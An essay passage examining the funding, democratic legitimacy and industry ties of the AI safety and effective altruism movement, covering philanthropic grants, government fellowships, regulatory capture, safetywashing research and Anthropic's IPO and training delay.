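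Critiques that people decide not to write leave no trace, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Cremer's work shows that a determined insider can publish fundamental objections, but it doesn't show how many others kept quiet. Funders could reduce the fear by giving critics long grants that do not depend on their conclusions. Disclosure would also help. Ahmed says people on the forums have sometimes advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice when several apparently independent voices share a funder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish the materials behind their claims and the results of attempts to find faults in them, so that outsiders can challenge those claims.

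In May 2022 Cremer said on a podcast that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She recalls the remark in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), written after FTX collapsed. She adds that she did not know at the time that Bankman-Fried was making extraordinarily risky bets with other people's money. Effective altruists were paying for criticism in 2022, but they still relied on him. Professional investors also missed the fraud, although their own money was at stake.

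## Private donors and democratic consent

Even if FTX had been an honest business, its founder's fortune would still have determined much of what researchers studied about the future of humanity. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably never arrive. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

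Some critics object to this sort of power whatever the donor's character. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about risks to everyone should answer to everyone.
2. A few donors, and the experts they support, shape which AI risks researchers study and governments regulate.
3. The people affected did not choose these donors and experts and cannot remove them.
4. Therefore their influence is illegitimate, even if their judgement is good.

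If a rich resident pays engineers to decide where a town's flood wall should go, and they choose the best place, her neighbours may be glad of the wall and still object that nobody asked them. Likewise, the argument that private donors lack democratic consent does not depend on whether they were right about AI.

Political theorists have made similar arguments about philanthropy in general. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich describes large foundations as an exercise of power by the rich that is accountable to neither customers nor voters, although American taxpayers subsidise it. He still defends foundations that try long-term experiments companies and governments avoid, because the public can later adopt whatever works. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can subordinate people even when it benefits them. Reich's defence suited AI safety well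 in 2016, when few governments were interested in the field, but less well now that its donors also pay for work on legislation.

### Cremer and Kemp's proposal

Cremer and Kemp (2021) made the democratic case in *Democratising Risk* while working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, for example, includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone.

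Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put those two futures in the same category. They cite one survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and a transhumanist association's 2007 survey in which 90% of the 760 members who responded were men. These figures are weak evidence about the public, since philosophers are not typical of it and the second survey left out transhumanists who never joined the association. Cremer and Kemp admit that much more research on public opinion is needed. Effective altruists are certainly not representative of humanity. Nolan and Forlini report that in a 2024 survey 68.8% of them were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.

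Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong. They still give three reasons for democratic control: humanity's future is a shared project, diverse groups make better judgements than uniform ones, and voters can block extreme measures. The first reason is about legitimacy, while the other two are predictions about results. The prediction about diverse groups rests partly on a mathematical model whose conditions real committees may not meet. The claim about extreme measures has more historical support. Cremer and Kemp cite the United States, which responded to nuclear weapons by letting a president order a launch alone and keeping much of the subject secret.

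Defenders reply that longtermists are over-represented in a very small field, while people with other values run nearly everything else. They argue that this division of labour benefits everybody, much as it does when religious people run many of the hospices. This is a good defence of a research field, but it is less convincing when the field's definitions enter legislation, because people who never chose the specialists then have to live under their rules.

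Extinction is also the subject where it matters least that experts are unrepresentative, since almost every moral outlook counts it as terrible. People disagree much more about what to give up to prevent it. A transhumanist may see a long halt to AI development as a disaster in itself, while someone who never wanted digital descendants may see it as a small sacrifice for safety. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from which futures are desirable, and to put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

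They don't specify how such an assembly would work, but if organisers chose 150 people at random from the whole world, about 27 would be Indian and six American. The margin of error on an even split would be about eight percentage points, so a vote of 80 to 70 would be weak evidence of what most people want, whereas 120 to 30 would be a clear result. A donor could still influence the choice of question, briefing papers and expert witnesses. Assemblies are also slow. France's 150-member citizens' convention on climate took about nine months to agree on its proposals.

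Many colleagues disliked the paper. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) says that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied under her post that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and one added that whoever had issued the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". MacAskill offered to help fund more criticism. The replies were decent, but they also illustrate the objection, because researchers had to rely on the goodwill of a few people. Cremer wanted to break up the large funders and give the community some control over grants.

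### What donors spend

Funding has since grown. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risk up to December 2021. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That sum covers technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. The annual figure was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026.

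Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Rough estimates from public information suggest that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, and that its share may fall to around 55% in 2026 as other funders expand. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million through it across all causes in 2025, more than twice as much as before.

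A typical Coefficient Giving grant now requires active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The organization took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. This speed makes sense if powerful AI is a few years away. It also means a handful of employees can quickly commit more than seven times what the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League for three years.

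The table compares AI safety donations with other money spent to influence AI and its regulation in 2025. The lobbying figures are rounded from the companies' disclosures.

| Who | What for | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | AI's effects on work, democracy, education and culture | $100 million a year (a pledge of $500 million over five years) |
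| Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors | Electing opponents of strict AI regulation | $125 million raised |
| Meta | Federal lobbying on all subjects | $26 million |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | $3 million |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | $3 million |

Coefficient Giving committed about three and a half times as much as Humanity AI's yearly average, and the ratio for 2026 will be about ten to one. AI ethics has other funders, but critics are right that it receives much less money than AI safety.

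The comparison with companies is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's total is more than ten times what the three companies spent on lobbying, but most of it pays for research and training rather than meetings with legislators. Lobbying disclosures also omit advertising, think tanks and the experts companies already employ. Leading the Future raised almost four times the three companies' combined lobbying budget. Donors clearly have a large influence on which risks researchers study, but their influence on law faces well-funded opposition.

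Donors could become even more powerful. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. He compares this to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

### Fellows in government

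The best evidence of donors' influence on government concerns their funding of staff rather than research grants. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, described the organisation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

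The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the main programme, which selects, trains and pays people with technical knowledge and matches them with offices that want a fellow. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the defence and commerce departments. Many stayed on in government jobs. According to Horizon's own review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its programmes helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years.

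Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so any connection is unconfirmed. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake.

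Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their opinions and leaves the fellows' work to the host office. Some fellows have publicly criticised apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon also publishes profiles of fellows, so "covert" is a strong word for the programme. But a funder can have influence without giving orders. If an office can't afford its own AI expert, and most of the free ones come from a programme that effective altruism's opportunities board lists under "global catastrophic risks", legislators will probably hear more about those risks than about biased hiring software.

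Fifteen congressional fellows is a small number beside 535 members of Congress, but few members have anyone on staff who understands AI. Congress could reduce its dependence on them by paying for its own experts. It had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose until it closed the office in 1995.

Voters can resist donors more easily in an election than in the drafting of a bill, whose details they don't vote on. In 2022 a political fund that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist, in a Democratic primary for a seat in Oregon. The spending was conspicuous, opponents campaigned against it, and Flynn lost heavily. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), who works in AI safety, says that people involved in writing legislation had described draft language about who may test AI models. The post urges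 colleagues to take part because the final text of most AI bills is still open. Any citizen may do that, but few hear about a draft at this stage.

### Whether private money is the problem

One reply is that all advocacy needs money. The Ford Foundation, whose wealth came from cars, supports Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and its trustees are also unelected. If private funding makes influence illegitimate, most AI ethics organisations, civil rights groups and environmental charities have the same defect as AI safety organisations.

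Critics can accept that conclusion. *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026), a lecture on philanthropy and democracy given in Delft in April 2026, calls for measures to keep private money out of politics, journalism and education altogether. It also calls for protecting university humanities and social science departments, where researchers study society with methods that longtermists tend to neglect. The proposal is consistent, but critics would lose their own grants, and unless governments replaced that money, companies could still pay for their own research.

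More broadly, Crary charges that longtermist philanthropy launders the reputation of AI companies. In her account, it excuses the harm they do in pursuit of AGI by presenting AGI as humanity's most important charitable project. She quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." She also argues that AI itself weakens democracy, because officials who hand decisions to machines lose expertise and deal less often with people who disagree with them. Her example is the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency.

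Musk's remark fits her account well, but one of her main examples of funding does not. She mentions that the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. These donors were rich, but they funded a demand that public authorities restrain the industry.

That case complicates the democratic argument. If everyone should have a say in decisions about risks to everyone, the decision to build a dangerous system needs public consent most of all, yet company executives make it without asking. A donor who funds a campaign for legislators to decide is using undemocratic means to put the question before a more democratic body. The democratic objection is stronger when donors settle the matter themselves, for example by choosing what counts as a safety problem and training nearly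 everyone legislators might consult about it.

Chappell defends billionaire philanthropy by comparing it with what billionaires would otherwise do. Few people call it undemocratic when a rich man buys a yacht, so it seems odd to complain when he spends the same money on saving lives. People who want legislators to decide how to use the money can campaign for higher taxes, but shaming donors will not move their fortunes to the treasury. He is right about bed nets, but paying for advice to legislators is different because, unlike buying a yacht, it can give the donor a say in the laws that other people live under. Someone could consistently welcome Moskovitz's gifts to malaria charities and want strict limits on his gifts to policy groups.

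A size limit is more defensible than a ban. Reich's defence of foundations depends on there being many of them with different aims, so that none dominates. When one organisation supplies over half of a field's private funding, a researcher it rejects has few alternatives. More donors would help only if they disagreed with one another, because ten foundations that all took the same adviser's recommendations would be little better than one.

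### People without a vote

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, yet Congress and a few state legislatures make most of the laws that govern the leading AI companies. If everyone at risk should have a say, an American law would not meet that standard even if it passed without any private lobbying. Effective altruists can claim that they at least try to count foreigners equally, while American legislators are elected to represent their own constituents.

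People who will live in later centuries cannot vote today. One reader of Cremer's post complained that the paper never mentions how hard it would be to include them in a democracy. Longtermists might say that they speak for these people, since voters and politicians often neglect anything beyond the next election. Future generations need advocates, but they never appointed longtermists and cannot dismiss them for doing the job badly. Future generations would presumably want humanity to survive, but it is much less certain that they would want it to settle the galaxy or would accept ubiquitous surveillance for the sake of safety.

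Longtermist donors' good intentions towards future people, who cannot vote, therefore justify listening to these donors but do little to justify letting them decide. Governments can represent future people in other ways. Wales, for example, has a commissioner for future generations whose duties are set out in law and whom ministers can replace.

### Public agreement

Donors could also answer that the public now agrees with them. Most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but the poll didn't measure support for any policy. Two surveys from 2025 are better evidence of agreement on policy. In a Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Pew survey, 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

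These answers support regulation in general, but they don't show that people want the particular rules donors favour. Someone who asks for "AI safety" in a poll may be thinking of scams or of children talking to chatbots. Elected officials have also taken the opposite side. Nolan and Forlini report that President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown in September 2026, while the Pentagon declared its support for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump can point to an election, although people were voting on many subjects besides AI.

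Some journalists think donors produced public support for slowing AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) describes a premeditated effort to win support for a government slowdown through political funds, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026) links supporters of Anthropic to groups that issue warnings about AI. Planning a campaign is not improper in itself, since trade unions and churches do it too. It is also hard to tell how much the campaign changed public opinion. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction only modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe. Years of messages might have a larger effect, but people were also using AI and reading about its accidents during those years, which could have changed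 their views too.

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the more serious charge that the movement's leaders hid their priorities, recruiting people with appeals about global poverty while caring mainly about AI. She quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only for drawing people into "the actual plot", and the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought in 2015 that supporters should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public. These quotations are damaging, but both men posted them on open forums, others in the movement objected to the practice, and a 2019 guide told organisers to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. The quotations show that several influential people preferred to hide their priorities, but not that the founders planned the deception from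 the start, as Weiss-Blatt claims.

Suppose a donor pays for a fellow who helps write a law on reporting AI accidents, and 70% of voters support the law. If those voters already wanted such a law, the donor has helped them get it. If an honest campaign persuaded them, they have consented in the ordinary way. If nobody told them who paid for the fellow or the campaign, their support is weaker evidence of consent, because some might have been more sceptical had they known. Disclosing the funding would largely fix this problem for the future, provided opponents could be heard and a later legislature could repeal the law, but it would not undo an irreversible choice, such as allowing companies to build a system that people cannot control.

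## Ties to the companies that build AI

Some of the donors who fund work to restrain AI companies were also early funders of those companies. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. In 2021 several senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, and Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were among its main early investors. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and his sister Daniela, its president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025.

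Critics conclude that AI safety helps the industry it warns about. They describe four ways this could happen:

- People and money from AI safety helped to found and staff the leading companies.
- Warnings about the enormous power of AI advertise the product.
- Laws about extreme risks favour the companies that already dominate the market.
- Research labelled as safety improves the product, or makes ordinary progress look like safety.

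None of these requires anyone to intend it.

### Founders, money and staff

Weeks after FTX collapsed, Gebru argued in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism was driving a race to build harmful systems. Her main example was OpenAI, which began in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Peter Thiel and others. Both men spoke at effective altruist conferences around that time. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, other companies hurried to build larger ones. Gebru added that Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it from billionaires in the movement.

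The early investments are better evidence than a conference speech that effective altruists helped start the race, and they are good evidence, but they are weaker evidence about what kept it going. Gebru describes how OpenAI stopped people from sharing realistic faces made with its image generator, then dropped the rule after a newer company, Stability AI, called such measures "paternalistic". She doesn't connect Stability AI to effective altruism. Anthropic has also outgrown its first backers. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its largest investors by the time it went public.

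A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Gebru was wrong to say that investors' interests had taken over safety research. But the reader said the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the harms she listed, such as the exploitation of data workers and the concentration of power.

Staff may now matter more than money. Engineers who fear AI might refuse to build it, so a company that convinces them it is careful can hire people its rivals can't. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, moved to Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) reported soon afterwards that Anthropic had benefited most from such worries. Karnofsky accepts that hiring such people speeds up AI. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said that some people work on making AI more capable because they care about safety. He expected progress to slow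 slightly if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies.

### Warnings as advertising

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November 2026, and Shultz notes that the company warned investors in its filing that AI might end the world. American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, so the warning may not have been a boast. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much, and some may have liked that it seemed both powerful and responsible, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of either.

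Warnings from people who lose money by giving them are harder to explain as advertising. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned two months before he would have received his shares. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere, but argues that he was a long-standing "doomer" who entered the industry and later resigned publicly with help from an effective altruist network. Even if that is right, Coxon accused his employer of gambling with human survival, which would be a strange way to advertise it.

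Even sincere warnings about AI could attract investment beyond what the products attract on their own, but Swoboda and colleagues thought that ChatGPT was enough to explain the investment boom.

### Rules that favour incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on audits and reports. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion. The larger company may welcome the rule because it hurts smaller competitors more.

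New York's RAISE Act fits this theory poorly because it exempts smaller developers. A better argument for capture is that companies wrote the safety frameworks that lawmakers then used as a model. The laws may therefore require little that the companies were not already doing, while allowing them to say that the government regulates them.

The history of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, supports both sides. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which they would have had no reason to do if AI safety were merely the industry's lobby. But the bill's history also suggests that a company safety advocates trust can be well placed to weaken a bill. Anthropic asked for changes that limited the state's power to act before a disaster, and only later said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

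Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. In November he proposed principles for a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- Companies assess the risks of their models.
- They test the models and submit to audits.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
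- A speed limit restricts the use of AI to improve AI.
- Companies pace the development of the most capable models.

These rules would mainly affect Anthropic and a few rivals, so they don't seem designed to keep out small competitors. But a rule that slows every company down wouldn't make the leading company fall behind, and might even protect its lead. Supporting a law is therefore better evidence of good faith when the law would hurt the supporter more than its rivals.

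### Safetywashing

The term "safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from inside the field. Crary makes a similar complaint about philanthropy and mentions gas companies that advertise their work with conservationists.

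Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single ability score. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on various safety tests, scored so that higher was always safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

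| What the test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Holding conversations that people would like (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks people have written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
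| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were no more distinct from ability than the ability tests were from each other. About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with ability. A company could train a larger model, report better results on TruthfulQA and call this progress on safety, even though the model would probably give more flattering answers and contain more information about weapons.

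Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although the test's makers had included that part only for comparison and scores on it mostly rose with models' general ability. Scores on most other bias tests did not. Models did not become fair just by becoming more capable, which supports AI ethics researchers who say that bias needs separate work.

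The study shows that capability can be mistaken for safety, but not that safety research speeds up capability, because comparing different models cannot establish what a safety technique does to any one of them. The history of ChatGPT is better evidence for that. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They wanted systems to do what people intend. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that only continued text into an assistant that followed instructions, which made the model safer and much easier to sell. People worried about safety found the method first, though somebody else would probably have found it anyway.

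Ren and colleagues think safetywashing has three causes: people assume that whatever a well-known safety researcher does is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, says companies also pay for some safety research themselves. OpenAI has offered grants for work on aligning superhuman systems, and the British government's Alignment Project draws on money from industry, venture capital and philanthropy. Outsiders will struggle to tell whose interests shaped the research because it has so many kinds of funder.

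### New critics in 2026

Money from effective altruists helped build Anthropic, which may now enrich the movement. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that selling its shares will bring the movement billions of dollars. Shultz also thinks that many of the company's newly rich employees are effective altruists or sympathetic to them.

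Promises of company shares can give safety groups a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor promises $800 million of Anthropic shares to safety groups, and a proposed law would cut the share price by 20%. The groups would lose $160 million if the law passed. They might support it anyway, but they would have a reason to hesitate even if the donor never mentioned the law. Donors could remove most of the conflict by selling the shares before they make any promises.

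In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the sale, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to stop the industry. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. Williams considers the danger real and the movement unfit to deal with it, which is almost the reverse of the complaint that effective altruists exaggerate the danger.

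The blogger Venkatesh Rao accepts that the movement's stated aims are mostly good. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) describes an "EA formation" that stretches from philanthropy and rationalism into parts of the AI industry, and worries about how its members reason. He thinks they are practised at moving an estimate from 80% to 60%, but bad at doubting the framework that produced it. For example, an Anthropic employee might carefully estimate a 60% chance that the company does more good than harm, but never ask whether such a number should settle a question that affects everyone. Rao wants other institutions to check the formation's power.

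Some of the harshest critics of these ties also fear that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2026 Bengio published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He and Gebru want much the same thing from AI researchers, for nearly opposite reasons. Gebru thinks the researchers are building faulty products and using a fantasy as cover, while Bengio thinks the products could become dangerous enough to kill everyone. Answering Gebru by proving that AI is powerful strengthens Bengio's objection.

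### The insiders' defence

Karnofsky and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, have given the fullest defences of working there. Put together, their case has five steps:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A careful company at the frontier can reduce the risk in ways that outsiders cannot.
3. It will do so even when this costs it money or time.
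4. These benefits outweigh whatever it adds to the race.
5. Therefore careful people can do more good by joining such a company than by staying away.

Karnofsky denies that the race to build AI is like littering, where everyone would be better off if people who think alike all stopped. He told Wiblin that too many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that if Anthropic withdrew, those developers would be delighted and would hire its staff.

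Karnofsky was probably right about one company leaving the race on its own, but his claim is weaker as a description of the whole industry in late 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Altman joined Amodei in warning about the technology in September. OpenAI's leaders then proposed limits that companies could pass only by showing adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). If these leaders mean what they say, at least two of the leading companies would slow down if others did, and the race is partly a coordination problem, which Karnofsky denied.

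Srinivasan's complaint that effective altruists take everyone else's behaviour as given also applies to this argument. Each of two companies can truthfully say that the other would continue without it, and by acting on this they keep the race going. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in a 2026 book that people could stop the race, and that business interests stand in the way.

Karnofsky names three things that only a frontier AI company can do: develop cheap safety measures for rivals to copy, compete with them for staff by being more responsible, and tell the world what its models can do. He compares this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners used to hand out leaflets promoting veganism, but had far more success pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many companies promised to, and he estimates that about half or more of the promises have been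 kept. The change was cheap for the companies and helped a great many birds.

The example is encouraging about corporate reform, but the campaigners did not have to start an egg company of their own, so it supports outside pressure at least as well as work inside companies. Research on the strongest models is a better argument for working inside, because only the companies have those models. Amodei's own proposals would weaken that argument, though. If a law gave outside evaluators the same access as employees, people could study the most dangerous systems without helping to build them.

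Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is wary of any plan in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He mentions complaints that the company has weakened its safety policy, and says the possibility of such revisions shows the limits of voluntary promises. One reader asked him whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to leave the AI race. That is now unlikely. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that public shareholders have almost no control, while the seven founders together hold just over half the votes on most matters. The founders therefore can't blame shareholders for a decision to stay in the race.

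Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, but is less sure than he would like. He adds that the comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise do. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks Anthropic could be the company that does it, and believes a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. One reader replied that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another thought that he and the critic only disagreed about which arguments were stronger.

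Carlsmith also argues that a person can do good inside a company that does harm. This is true, and he may well be useful in his intended work on how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, but the argument defends his job and not the company. Torres objects to this kind of reasoning in general, recalling that MacAskill once recommended lucrative careers even in what he called "immoral organizations" and encouraged Bankman-Fried to pursue one. The comparison is partly unfair to Carlsmith, who is not trying to get rich, but he and Bankman-Fried both accepted a harm because they themselves estimated that the good would be greater. Carlsmith seems to be aware of this problem, and writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

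### Six weeks

Anthropic's training delay tests whether a careful company will slow down when needed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted higher standards of security and alignment before training its next model. It put off the start from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require that wait to last 60 to 90 days.

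In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits with the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a stricter rule that would cap the share of computing power companies use for capabilities research. The table adds the AI Futures Project's estimate for the training delay.

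| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI rapidly improves itself |

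The milestones differ slightly and the models behind the estimates are speculative, so only the large differences mean much. Delaying training postpones the danger by about 6% of the delay's length, probably because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals don't wait. A short wait achieves more because it is repeated with every model. Even so, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped that pacing would add a year or two.

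Critics who fear extinction want a greater slowdown than Amodei proposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After Amodei's first essay he thought Anthropic was proposing to slow to 50, but after the second he revised this to 85, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the second essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

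The delay is modest evidence for the defence. Anthropic gave up some time without being forced to, less than two weeks after selling its shares, and a company interested only in winning would be unlikely to do that. A reader of StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But the delay hurt the company so little that its share price rose, and one company's restraint will barely delay the danger unless others copy it. So the strongest part of the defence may be what Anthropic says to legislators rather than what it does alone.

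### Attacks from Washington

In September 2026, American officials who want the AI industry to grow quickly attacked AI safety, which would be surprising if AI safety simply served the industry. Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who called their ideology "dangerous". Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, compared effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) and said they wanted to restrict Americans' access to AI.

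Gebru says effective altruists speed up AI development, while the officials say they slow it down. Both could be partly right, because people who helped start the race to build AI in 2015 may be slowing it in 2026.

The attacks had other motives too. Nolan and Forlini think officials wanted to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation, and feared that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The Pentagon was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

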